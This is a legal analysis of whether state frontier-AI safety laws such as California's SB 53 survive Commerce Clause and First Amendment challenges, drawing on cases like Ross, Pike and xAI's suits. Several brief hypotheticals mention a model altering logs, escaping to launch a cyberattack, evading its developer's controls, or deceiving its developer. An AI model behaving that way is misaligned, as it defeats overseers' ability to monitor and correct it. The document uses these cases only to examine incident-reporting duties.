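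The order seems written to meet an argument about relevance. It requires the notice to explain how a fragmented set of AI laws threatens broadband construction and the growth of AI services that need fast networks. The Court has applied the relevance requirement loosely, and the link might be plausible for a state law that made online AI services much harder to offer. The link is strained for SB 53, because reporting a safety incident to a California state office has almost no effect on whether a rural town gets fiber.

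### The administration's best case and the states' reply

The strongest version of the administration's position does not depend on the order having any legal force over the states. The president may direct the government's lawyers to sue, and a state law that violates the Constitution is invalid even if Congress has never passed a statute on AI. The strictest large state can in effect set the rules for the whole country, including people who never voted for its legislators, and companies would reorganize their work around those rules if the administration waited for Congress. Whether a state law with this reach violates the Commerce Clause is a separate question from whether federal law preempts it.

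The administration can also invoke the First Amendment, and Manatt expected it to attack state laws as compelled speech. *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is a useful precedent for that argument. California had required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A federal appeals court ruled that this part of the law probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies state their views on controversial subjects. SB 53 similarly makes developers explain how they judge a disputed risk.

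The states can answer that courts are more lenient when a law makes a business disclose facts about its product. The results of a weapons test or the date of an incident are closer to ordinary safety information than to opinions about hate speech. A company's judgment about which risks are acceptable is harder to classify, so the free-speech challenge is a more serious threat to SB 53 than any of the preemption arguments.

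The states can argue that the administration is asking courts for preemption that Congress twice declined to pass. Congress's refusal gives state laws no special protection, because removing a clause from a bill creates no law, but it makes it difficult to argue that existing federal statutes already preempt them. The complaint about start-ups also applies poorly to the frontier laws, since their heaviest duties fall only on large developers.

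The order did not noticeably discourage state legislators. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that they introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that Republicans sponsored some of them. Asked about Trump's threat, state senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois act, said her state was "pretty independent."

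## Whether the Commerce Clause bars state rules on AI development

No federal statute displaces the state frontier laws, so their opponents also rely on the dormant Commerce Clause. Under this doctrine, courts limit the burdens states may place on interstate commerce, even where Congress has not acted. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, has made the fullest argument for using the doctrine against rules on AI development.

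### One model for the whole country

*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) starts from the fact that a developer makes one model and offers it everywhere. A company in Seattle or Austin can't write a safety protocol for New York alone, because the protocol has to describe how the company tests and protects its only model. New York's rule would therefore govern work done in another state, on a product that people in all fifty states use. If the rule forced the company to change the model or delay its release, it would affect customers everywhere. a16z's *Who Regulates AI* says such rules risk "setting national standards that bind the entire industry".

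Perault and Ramaswamy add that a developer can't easily avoid the rule by leaving the state, the way a farmer can stop shipping pork to California. Even if the developer stops dealing with New Yorkers, its model may still be used there because another company has built a product on it or someone has downloaded the weights. A license that bans use in New York is easy to ignore. The developer also can't always pass the cost on to New Yorkers, since the leading chatbots have free versions with no price to raise.

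These critics also see little benefit to the state in the laws' required protocols, assessments and disclosures. They doubt that such paperwork makes anyone safer, and think it could do harm by diverting a small company's staff from everyday safety problems to improbable catastrophes. They want states to punish fraud, discrimination and other harmful uses of AI within their borders, and to leave regulation of the national market to Congress.

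Others support parts of this argument. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* argues that AI is much more closely tied to interstate commerce than the products states regulated in earlier eras. In The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law traces the ban on regulating beyond a state's borders to several parts of the Constitution, so the ban would not depend on the dormant Commerce Clause alone. BakerHostetler's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* reports that the Justice Department's memorandum creating its AI task force listed undue interference with interstate commerce among the grounds for suing states. But when the department announced that it was joining xAI's suit against Colorado, it described its own claim as one of equal protection.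 xAI had made a Commerce Clause claim in the suit, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

Perault and Ramaswamy wrote in early September 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53 and New York rewrote its bill, so some of their complaints no longer apply. They worried most about start-ups, which the three laws largely spare, and objected to New York's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, which the legislature has since dropped. Their central claim, about rules for a company's only model, still applies to the laws in force.

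### The doctrine before 2023

The dormant Commerce Clause mainly bans protectionism, in which a state favors its own businesses by burdening those of other states. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law that required out-of-state beer merchants to affirm that their Connecticut prices were no higher than their prices in neighboring states. The law applied only to interstate sellers, and it discouraged them from cutting prices in neighboring states.

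In *Healy*, the Court also criticized state laws whose "practical effect" is to control commerce wholly outside the state. Challengers based a separate objection, extraterritoriality, on that language. They also cited *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), about an Illinois law that let a state official scrutinize takeover bids, including offers to buy shares from people outside Illinois. Four justices thought the law was invalid because it directly regulated transactions wholly outside the state, but a majority struck it down because its nationwide burden outweighed its benefits to Illinois.

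The majority took that method of weighing from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a company to pack its Arizona cantaloupes within the state, to protect the reputation of Arizona growers. The company would have had to build a $200,000 packing plant it didn't need. The Court held that a law that treats everyone alike and affects interstate commerce only incidentally is valid unless its burden on that commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". The burden a court will tolerate depends on the importance of the local interest and on whether the state could have served it with less effect on other states. Arizona lost because its interest was slight and it was forcing a business to do work in Arizona that could be done more efficiently elsewhere.

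The Court has been strictest about transportation. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), it struck down an Illinois rule requiring a particular kind of mudguard on trucks. The mudguards cost only about $30 a truck, but changing them on the way into Illinois could take two to four hours of labor. Illinois had defended the rule as a safety measure, so a state law can be struck down even if its purpose is safety.

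### How the justices divided over pork

The closest precedent for the AI dispute is the Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lacked space to turn around. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farms elsewhere. Producers estimated that compliance would raise farm costs by 9.2 percent and require $290 million to $348 million in new capital.

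The pork producers' argument was similar to the one a16z makes about AI models. Because processors sell parts of one pig to buyers around the country, a farmer might have to raise the whole animal by California's rules even if most of the meat went to other states. The Biden administration supported the producers, while New York and Illinois supported California.

The lower courts dismissed the case before trial, and the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by five votes to four. The justices divided differently on each question.

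| Question in *Ross* | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is a state law almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control commerce elsewhere? | None | All nine |
| Can courts weigh burdens against benefits in a case like this one? | Six: Roberts, Alito, Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Three: Gorsuch, Thomas, Barrett |
| Did the producers adequately allege a substantial burden on interstate commerce? | Five: Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Barrett, Jackson | Four: Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan |
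| Should the producers' case continue? | Four: Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Five: Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan, Barrett |

A majority therefore accepted each step of the producers' balancing claim. Five justices thought the producers had alleged a substantial burden (The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, reached the same count), and six thought a court could weigh it. But only four accepted both steps, so the producers lost. Only four justices found the burden insufficient, though Perault and Ramaswamy write that a majority did. They also write that Chief Justice Roberts's group would have invalidated the law, but that group would only have sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the producers had a valid claim under *Pike*.

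Justice Barrett thought California's pork law imposed a substantial burden, but that no court could weigh farmers' money against Californians' moral objection to cruelty. The main benefit of a frontier AI law would be fewer deaths and less damage, which government agencies routinely compare with money when they assess safety rules. Courts could therefore weigh its burdens and benefits more easily than the pork law's. A challenger who proved heavy costs might get further than the pork producers did, but would still have to show that those costs outweighed the law's benefits.

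The justices also disagreed about the market power of large states. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that many producers could not afford to give up California's 13 percent of the pork market, so California was in effect regulating farms nationwide. He warned that another state might ban goods made by workers paid less than $20 an hour. Justice Gorsuch, writing for three justices, answered that if market size mattered, voters in large states would have less power over local sales than voters in small ones. The same answer applies to the complaint that California is too important a market for AI companies to leave.

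### What remains of the extraterritoriality rule

In rejecting the "almost per se" rule, the Supreme Court observed that many state laws, perhaps most, influence behavior in other states, as tax, libel, securities and environmental laws do. The Court explained *Healy* as a case about protectionism and price controls, and distinguished *Edgar* because the law there directly regulated out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state. California's law, by contrast, covered only pork that companies chose to sell in California.

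Appeals courts have since upheld several state laws that have effects in other states. In *National Shooting Sports Foundation v. James* (2025), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, rejected gun companies' challenge to a New York law that makes them liable for manufacturing or marketing that contributes to danger in the state. In *Flynt v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, upheld California restrictions that bar the state's card-room owners from investing in most casinos elsewhere.

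The Eighth Circuit ruled the other way in 2025, as Perault and Ramaswamy report. Minnesota had regulated what manufacturers charged wholesalers for certain drugs that eventually reached Minnesota consumers, even when both companies were outside the state. That law resembles the pricing laws in *Healy*, but the frontier laws set no prices.

An older ruling gives challengers more help in Illinois. In *Legato Vapors v. Cook* (2017), the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois and Indiana, held that Indiana could not impose its detailed rules for making vaping liquid on factories in other states, even when the liquid was sold in Indiana. Those rules included requirements for sinks and for contracts with security firms. The same reasoning would threaten an Illinois rule on exactly how a Texas company must guard its model weights. But *Legato* is hard to reconcile with *Ross*, which let California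 set conditions for barns in Iowa. The Illinois act also lets the company choose its security measures.

Frazier acknowledged in House testimony that some scholars doubt a separate extraterritoriality rule ever existed. Frazier's argument from other constitutional provisions partly avoids this problem. Kavanaugh raised a similar possibility in *Ross*, in an opinion no other justice joined.

### Lessons from the internet cases

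Courts have already considered state rules on a similar technology, the internet. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal trial judge struck down a New York law against sending sexual material to minors online. Website owners at the time had no reliable way to tell New Yorkers from anyone else, so obeying the law meant changing what everyone saw. The Second Circuit used similar reasoning against a Vermont law in *American Booksellers Foundation v. Dean* (2003).

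The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* argues that technology has undermined those rulings, because companies can now detect a user's location, verify ages and switch features on or off by state. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check ages, and noted how much the internet had changed since its early cases. *Paxton* was about free speech, but the essay argues that the Court's view of technology should also apply to the Commerce Clause. The Ninth Circuit had already used similar reasoning in *Greater Los Angeles Agency on Deafness v. CNN* (2014), finding that CNN could add captions for Californian viewers and leave its site unchanged for everyone else.

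This answers a16z well for rules on use. A company can show Utah users a notice that they are talking to a machine without showing it to anyone else. The answer is weaker for rules on training, which the essay doesn't address. A developer can block Californians from its chatbot, but it can't retrain the model for them without paying for much or all of the work again. Location tools also can't control a model whose weights are already on other people's computers. But these tools do give the developer of a closed model a practical way to leave a state, one of the choices that four justices in *Ross* thought the pork producers had.

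### How each law defines its territory

New York's bill of June 2025 applied to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state", and the 2026 amendments kept that scope. California's SB 53 and Illinois's act have no comparable clause. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by what the person has trained or started to train, wherever that happened.

The California and Illinois laws do not expressly cover only developers doing business in the state, but a judge could still limit them to companies and events with a real connection to the state, without ruling on the Constitution. California's highest court presumes that the legislature did not intend a statute to apply outside the state unless it made that clear, a rule the court used in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011). Illinois courts apply a similar presumption. Legislators in both states could remove much of the doubt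 by adding a sentence that limits coverage to developers doing business there.

### A Texas developer with customers in California

Suppose that Larkfield, the hypothetical large developer, trains its model in Texas and sells access to it in California.

Larkfield would have little basis for claiming discrimination, because SB 53 treats it the same as a rival in San Francisco. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, so the law burdens major local companies as well as outsiders. SB 53 also puts its heaviest duties on large companies, although Perault and Ramaswamy suspect that costly AI rules may protect large local companies from outside challengers.

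New York and Illinois have fewer frontier developers, so out-of-state companies will bear most of the cost of their laws. That alone does not make a law discriminatory. In *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld Maryland's ban on oil producers running gas stations, even though the state had no oil producers and so the ban fell entirely on out-of-state companies.

**Extraterritoriality.** *Ross* defeats any claim that relies only on the law's effects in Texas, because Larkfield chose to sell in California. Its lawyers could point to one real difference, which is that the pork law in *Ross* regulated sales inside California, while SB 53 regulates the company itself. Some of SB 53's duties concern events in Texas before any sale, such as Larkfield's discovery that an unreleased model was altering logs.

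California could reply that a state may act against out-of-state conduct that causes harm within its borders, as a cyberattack by an escaped model might. The Court accepted that principle for criminal law in *Strassheim v. Daily* (1911) and cited the case in *Ross*. This argument is strong where the company already does business in California and the state asks only for a report. It would be weaker if California tried to direct the experiments inside the Texas laboratory.

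A court that applied *Pike* would probably uphold SB 53, because the law places little burden on interstate commerce. It doesn't require Larkfield to change its model. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) points out that every frontier developer already creates and publishes the kind of safety protocol the law requires. Larkfield has only one model, so it can't set up a separate Californian operation as a pork producer might. But it can use the same documents everywhere, and telling people in Ohio how it tests the model does them no obvious harm.

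### A Texas developer with none

Now suppose Larkfield blocks Californians from its service and has no office, staff or customers in the state. If a court reads the definition literally, SB 53 still covers Larkfield because it trained a large enough model. A fine for failing to publish a framework would punish a Texas company for what it did in Texas. Discrimination would still be hard to prove, since the law would treat a California company the same way. But the case would look much more like *Edgar* than *Ross*, and Larkfield could also argue that California courts lack jurisdiction over it.

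The burden argument would be stronger too. In *Ross*, Roberts, joined by three other justices, objected that California's law might force farmers to comply even if they did not want to sell there. Larkfield would be in the same position, and the law's lack of an exemption for companies that do not sell in the state would further help its case.

Larkfield should win that case, but the ruling would have little effect. A court could hold that SB 53 does not apply to companies without a connection to California and leave the law in force for everyone else. New York's act wouldn't apply to a company with no connection to New York, since it covers only models developed, deployed or operated in the state. Few large developers are likely to give up the California market to avoid SB 53.

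A model can also reach California even if Larkfield doesn't sell it there. Suppose a Nevada software firm builds a tutoring product on the model and sells the product in Los Angeles. Larkfield could have banned such sales in its contract and cut the firm off for breaking the ban, so a judge might fairly treat its failure to ban them as a choice to enter the California market. Larkfield has no such control if it has published the weights. Perault and Ramaswamy say that the state proposals would therefore apply to every developer of an open model. The compute and revenue thresholds exclude most of those developers, but the objection is sound for a developer that crosses the thresholds, publishes its weights and does no business in the state.

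### The evidence a court would need

To apply *Pike*, a judge would need to know how much the law adds to a developer's costs, excluding work that the company would have done anyway or that another valid state law already requires. The judge would also need to know how much of the added cost falls on other states, whether the law delays or weakens products there, and whether a cheaper rule would work as well. To assess the benefits, the judge would need an estimate of how much the law reduces the chance or severity of a catastrophe that would hurt the state's own residents.

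Almost none of this evidence exists for the frontier laws. Perault and Ramaswamy's two articles don't estimate the cost of any of the three. They cite a legislative estimate that a different California bill, on automated decisions, might cost local governments hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They also cite a study of Europe's privacy law, which found that small companies' profits fell by 12 percent and large companies' by less than 5 percent.

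The pork producers in *Ross* alleged a 9.2 percent cost increase. Suppose Larkfield has $500 million in revenue and spends all of it. It would have to spend $46 million a year on compliance to match that increase. Twenty extra employees at $400,000 each would cost $8 million, or 1.6 percent. The staffing figure is invented, but the program would have to cost nearly six times as much to match the increase alleged in *Ross*.

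The benefits are harder to estimate. If ten large developers each spent that $8 million, the total would be $80 million a year. Reducing the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by 0.08 percentage points would be worth the same amount:

$80 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.0008, or 0.08 percent

*Pike* refers to local benefits, and about 12 percent of Americans live in California. If the damage were spread evenly across the population, California's share would be $12 billion, and the law would need to reduce the yearly chance of that damage by about 0.67 percentage points. Nobody can measure a change that small in the risk of an event that has never happened.

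Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *The Evidence Gap*, concede much of this. They write that judges "almost never have the data to do this well", and that the test would be vague even with figures. A law that imposed $2 of cost for every $1 of benefit might survive, and they ask whether $3 or $4 would be too much. They propose that legislatures publish estimates of costs and benefits with each AI bill and review the results every six to twelve months, that companies report their compliance costs anonymously, and that federal economists analyze state laws. These proposals are sensible whoever is right about the Constitution. But the lack of data is hard to reconcile with their claim, made seven months earlier, that the costs of many state AI bills "far outweigh local benefits". A challenger has to prove a clearly excessive burden, so the state usually wins when nobody has the figures.

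### Replies from the laws' defenders

Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), calls a16z's argument "legally dubious". He notes that the Court in *Pike* said it was not dealing with safety legislation, a field where it had long accepted local regulation. He also says that a16z's doubts about the benefits of New York's law are a policy judgment that the state's legislators and voters evidently rejected. A critic quoted in Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025) objected that the core of the Commerce Clause argument requires discrimination.

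These replies are mostly right about the three laws but make the doctrine sound simpler than it is. Bullock supports his point about policy judgments with a passage from Gorsuch's opinion in *Ross* that only three justices endorsed. Six justices thought courts could do the weighing that Gorsuch rejected, and a majority left open challenges to nondiscriminatory laws. *Bibb* also shows that judges have sometimes scrutinized a state's safety claims, at least in cases about trucking.

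The broadest version of the Commerce Clause argument is the least convincing. It holds that a state rule on AI development is invalid because it changes a national product or because several states have different rules. All nine justices rejected a similar argument in *Ross*. Accepting it would also endanger ordinary state product safety laws, since manufacturers often build one product to satisfy the strictest state.

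### Stricter laws that might fail

Bullock accepts that a state could not exempt its own developers from burdensome duties it imposed on outsiders. A requirement to do work within the state would be a less obvious violation. If Illinois amended its act to require auditors to examine frontier models at a data center in Illinois, a developer in Texas would have to move copies of its most valuable weights there. That requirement would closely resemble Arizona's order to pack cantaloupes in Arizona, and it would probably fail for the same reason.

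A ban on releasing dangerous models would raise a harder question. Perault and Ramaswamy imagine New York stopping a developer in Washington State from publishing an open model because someone might deploy it in New York. The order would deprive every other state of the model, and the developer could not avoid it by staying out of New York. *Edgar* would support the developer's case, as would Roberts's concern for producers who do not sell in the regulating state. But if tests showed that the model could help an amateur make a pathogen, the local benefit of stopping it would be very large, and a court might well find the burden justified. A ban triggered by a model's size, with no evidence of danger, would be much easier to attack. California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have been much easier to attack if the state had used it to stop a company with no Californian business from running its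 own model in Texas.

States could also adopt rules that no single model can satisfy. One state might require developers to train models to refuse detailed questions about viruses, while another prohibited the release of models trained that way. Developers would then have to make two models or withdraw from one of the states. The nearest precedent is *Bibb*, in which Arkansas required straight mudguards on trucks and Illinois required curved ones. The Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule, partly because at least 45 states allowed straight mudguards. A state that required a training method the rest of the country rejected would be in a similar position, although a court would first have to decide that a frontier model is more like an instrument of interstate transportation, such as the trucks in *Bibb*, than an ordinary good, such as the pork in *National Pork Producers v. Ross*.

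## Late 2025 to 2026: the first court cases over state AI laws

By early December 2026, no court had publicly ruled on the frontier law of California, New York or Illinois. The closest cases concerned two other laws, Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination and California's rule on disclosing training data. xAI brought both suits and argued in each that the state was violating its freedom of speech. SB 53 is open to the same argument, because most of its duties require a company to write something and publish it or send it to the state.

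### xAI's suit against Colorado

Colorado's 2024 act required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It covered consequential decisions, such as those on loans, jobs, insurance and school admissions, according to News From The States' *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law*. Governor Jared Polis signed it with "reservations" about its effect on innovation. Legislators could not agree on how to change it but postponed it until June 30, 2026.

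On April 9, 2026, xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court to block the act. In its complaint, xAI quoted doubts about the law from Polis and five other leading Colorado Democrats, including Weiser.

JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) counted six constitutional claims in xAI's suit, mostly about speech and equal protection. xAI argued that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that Colorado would force it to change its training data and system prompts (standing instructions that steer a model's answers) to suit the state's views. It also alleged that the law burdened interstate commerce and that key provisions were too vague to follow.

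The claim about expression has some support in earlier cases. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as expression, and xAI could argue that choosing what a model learns is similar. The state could reply with *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which the Second Circuit accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

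The Justice Department asked to join the case on April 24, and the court agreed, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). The department argued only that the act violated the Equal Protection Clause. An AI tool can treat groups differently without anyone intending it. For example, a lending model that isn't given applicants' sex might still turn down more women because it favors unbroken work histories. The department objected that Colorado made companies prevent such unintended effects while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes the department's criticism of the act's "explicit carveout" for algorithms designed to "redress historic discrimination".

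An order in April halted enforcement, apparently without deciding any of these claims. FindKnowDo's *DOJ Seeks to Block Colorado AI Anti-Discrimination Law* reports that Weiser agreed to suspend the act, so the order most likely reflected an agreement between the parties.

In May, Colorado replaced the act with a narrower law, Senate Bill 26-189. AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026), written before the bill became law, reported that the bill removed mandatory bias audits and disclosures, moved the start date to January 2027 and aimed to address the objections of xAI and the Justice Department. So the challengers got much of what they wanted, but they did not win a precedent they could use against another state.

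### Why Colorado is a poor test of SB 53

Even a full ruling on Colorado's act would have settled little about SB 53. The Justice Department's equal protection claim would not apply to SB 53, which does not tell companies to prevent unequal results by race or sex. xAI's main speech claim also fits SB 53 poorly, because Colorado's duty of care might have required a developer to change its model's answers, while SB 53 lets each large developer choose its own safeguards.

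The vagueness claim would also have concerned different wording under SB 53. Under Colorado's law, companies had to predict what a court would call reasonable care. SB 53 also has loose phrases, such as "materially increased catastrophic risk", but the framework it requires a company to follow is one the company wrote itself.

The case would have been more relevant to California's vetoed SB 1047, which required reasonable care and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. If developing a model is an expressive act, a state would need a strong justification for such a ban.

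### The challenge to California's training-data law

xAI's other suit concerns Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), California's law on disclosing training data. The "high-level summary" that developers must post has to cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the data, its approximate size, when the developer collected it, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect.

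*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes xAI's two main claims, one about trade secrets and one about speech. The trade-secret claim relies on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property, and publication permanently destroys its value. But Monsanto lost its claim for data it had submitted after Congress told companies what the government might disclose. California could similarly argue that companies have known about AB 2013 since September 2024. That argument would help less with older systems, because the law reaches back to 2022.

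On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law while xAI's case continued. xAI had not identified its secrets specifically enough, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal complaining of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

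The speech claim came closer to succeeding. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints Bernal's reasoning. He first decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between models. A hospital might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. xAI argued that California's real aim was to influence the views in its models' output, and cited a complaint about biased data that appeared in a legislative analysis. Bernal answered that the complaint came from a labor group that supported the bill, and that nothing in the law itself was aimed at changing models' output.

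He then asked whether the law required more disclosure than necessary. He thought it "strains credulity" that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries, but he did not have enough evidence to decide whether California had gone too far. xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, but it needed to show a likelihood of success to get an injunction.

Bernal also rejected the vagueness claim for now. The law lists topics after the phrase "high-level summary", and xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its complaint.

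Bernal's order left AB 2013 in force without deciding that it is constitutional. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* therefore overstates the order by calling it the first federal ruling upholding a state AI transparency law.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Among the groups supporting California, the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argued that a handful of large companies control what the public can learn about these systems, and that transparency laws let people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. xAI pressed its appeal on November 18, and the court had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

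A narrow ruling might depend on xAI's evidence or on the twelve topics. A broad free-speech ruling for xAI could threaten the disclosure duties in all three frontier laws, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns.

### Three tests for compelled disclosure

The First Amendment limits a government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes the three tests that courts apply when a law makes a company disclose information, and the choice of test often decides the case.

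**Strict scrutiny** is the default test for laws that dictate what someone must say. The state has to show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws meet that standard.

**Intermediate scrutiny** applies to commercial speech, such as advertising and some other information about products. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), a law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. Bernal applied this test to AB 2013.

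**Zauderer review** is the most lenient standard. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without saying that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require the missing information. A state can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome. Bernal was inclined to think AB 2013 met this standard, but doubted that the standard applied beyond misleading advertising.

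States could once rely on *Zauderer* to defend most requirements to disclose facts, but *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) changed that. California had required licensed pregnancy centers that opposed abortion to post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. The Supreme Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice concerned services the state provided and abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

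The Ninth Circuit has not set a clear standard since then. In 2019 it upheld a local rule requiring shops to warn customers that carrying a cell phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines. But Sokhansanj and Arnold report that courts have struck down cancer warnings for acrylamide, which is found in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the danger. Experts disagree at least as widely about AI risk.

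In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the social media case, the trial judge applied the *Zauderer* test and allowed California's reporting rules, but the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny instead. The appeals judges objected to the categories the state had chosen, but suggested that the state could make companies publish their existing content policies.

*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) is less famous but closer to frontier AI. It concerned a California law that required online services to assess the risks their products posed to children and say how they would reduce them. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and blocked that requirement because companies had to "opine on" the risk of harmful content. A safety framework also requires a company to assess a risk and describe its response. But the risk in *NetChoice* came from what children might read, so the state was in effect recruiting companies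 to judge other people's speech. Testing whether a model can help make a pathogen raises that concern much less.

### The climate ruling of November 2026

On November 9, 2026, nine days before xAI pressed its appeal, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws that the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had challenged. Published summaries of the decision do not mention SB 53, but the ruling may be the best available guide to how the court would treat that law.

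Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains how the judges divided the disclosures into three groups:

| Required disclosure | Test | Likely constitutional? |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own emissions and those from the energy it buys | Intermediate scrutiny | Yes |
| Emissions by suppliers, customers and others in its value chain | Strict scrutiny | No |
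| The financial risks that climate change poses to the company | Strict scrutiny | No |

The judges accepted that investors need accurate figures on a company's own emissions. They treated the financial-risk reports differently because companies would have to predict uncertain events, such as new laws and lawsuits, and judge how climate change should affect their strategy. In their view, California was making companies express value-laden opinions on a politically contested subject, within a framework the state prescribed, when it could have encouraged voluntary reports or regulated emissions directly.

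The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, so California can still present more evidence at trial. But later Ninth Circuit panels, including the one deciding xAI's appeal, will normally have to follow the ruling's legal reasoning.

### The arguments over safety frameworks

Developers could cite the climate ruling, with little adjustment, to challenge SB 53. A framework must explain which abilities could make a model catastrophically dangerous, and a release report must summarize the company's assessment of that danger. Both involve predictions about events that have never happened. The state also defined catastrophic risk and chose the ten matters a framework must address. The subject is contested, since opponents of SB 1047 called the risks it addressed "entirely theoretical".

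They could add that SB 53's disclosures are not commercial speech because customers are not their main audience. Bernal relied on consumers who compare models, but SB 53 is mainly meant to protect people who may never use one. A customer choosing a coding assistant has little reason to care whether it could help someone else build a weapon.

California's best reply is that SB 53 asks companies to describe their own products and practices. The *X Corp.* judges suggested that a state could make companies publish their existing policies, and a framework looks a lot like those. The law also doesn't require companies to express any particular opinion. Americans for Responsible Innovation saw a company's freedom to dismiss catastrophic risks as a weakness in SB 53, but that freedom would help the state in a free-speech case.

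Customers and investors also have more interest in these documents than the developers acknowledge. A bank that gives a model access to its systems would want to know whether the model has evaded its developer's controls, and an investor would want to know whether a company might have to withdraw its main product.

The state's argument is good for most of the framework but weaker for the risk assessments. A court could find that a company's account of its security practices is factual but that its view of a future catastrophe is opinion. If the court then applied strict scrutiny, preventing mass deaths would surely count as a compelling interest, but California would have to explain why it needed public summaries when confidential reports to the state might be enough. SB 53's own findings could weaken the state's case on this point, because they call such frameworks an industry best practice,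 and a developer could argue that voluntary disclosure was working.

The climate judges also suggested direct regulation. For frontier models, that would mean mandatory safeguards or a ban on dangerous releases, the provisions that companies fought hardest in SB 1047. If a court struck down disclosure requirements, states might have little else to try, which would be an odd result for AI companies. To resist such rules, developers would then need xAI's broader theory that building a model is itself expression.

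### The most and least exposed duties in SB 53

The published summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments are the part of SB 53 most vulnerable to legal challenge, followed by the framework's passages on danger thresholds and on when to release a model. These require the most judgment, and the company has to publish them.

The summaries of risks from internal use contain similar judgments, but companies send them confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services. Confidentiality reduces the burden on the company but does not remove the constitutional question, because the Ninth Circuit said in *NetChoice* that the First Amendment can apply even when only the government sees a report. The summaries may also cover unreleased models, which makes it harder to call the summaries information about a product for sale.

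Incident reports are safer from a First Amendment challenge, since they mostly give the date and a short description of something that has already happened. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that Oregon's required reports on prescription drugs were commercial speech because they contained economic information about particular products on the market. Incident reports differ in that a developer deceived by its model must decide whether the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and it could object to stating that conclusion.

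The basic release report should survive any of the more lenient tests, because a release date, a contact address or a list of supported languages can hardly be called an opinion. The trade-secret claim xAI made against AB 2013 would also be weak against SB 53, which lets companies redact trade secrets from the documents they publish.

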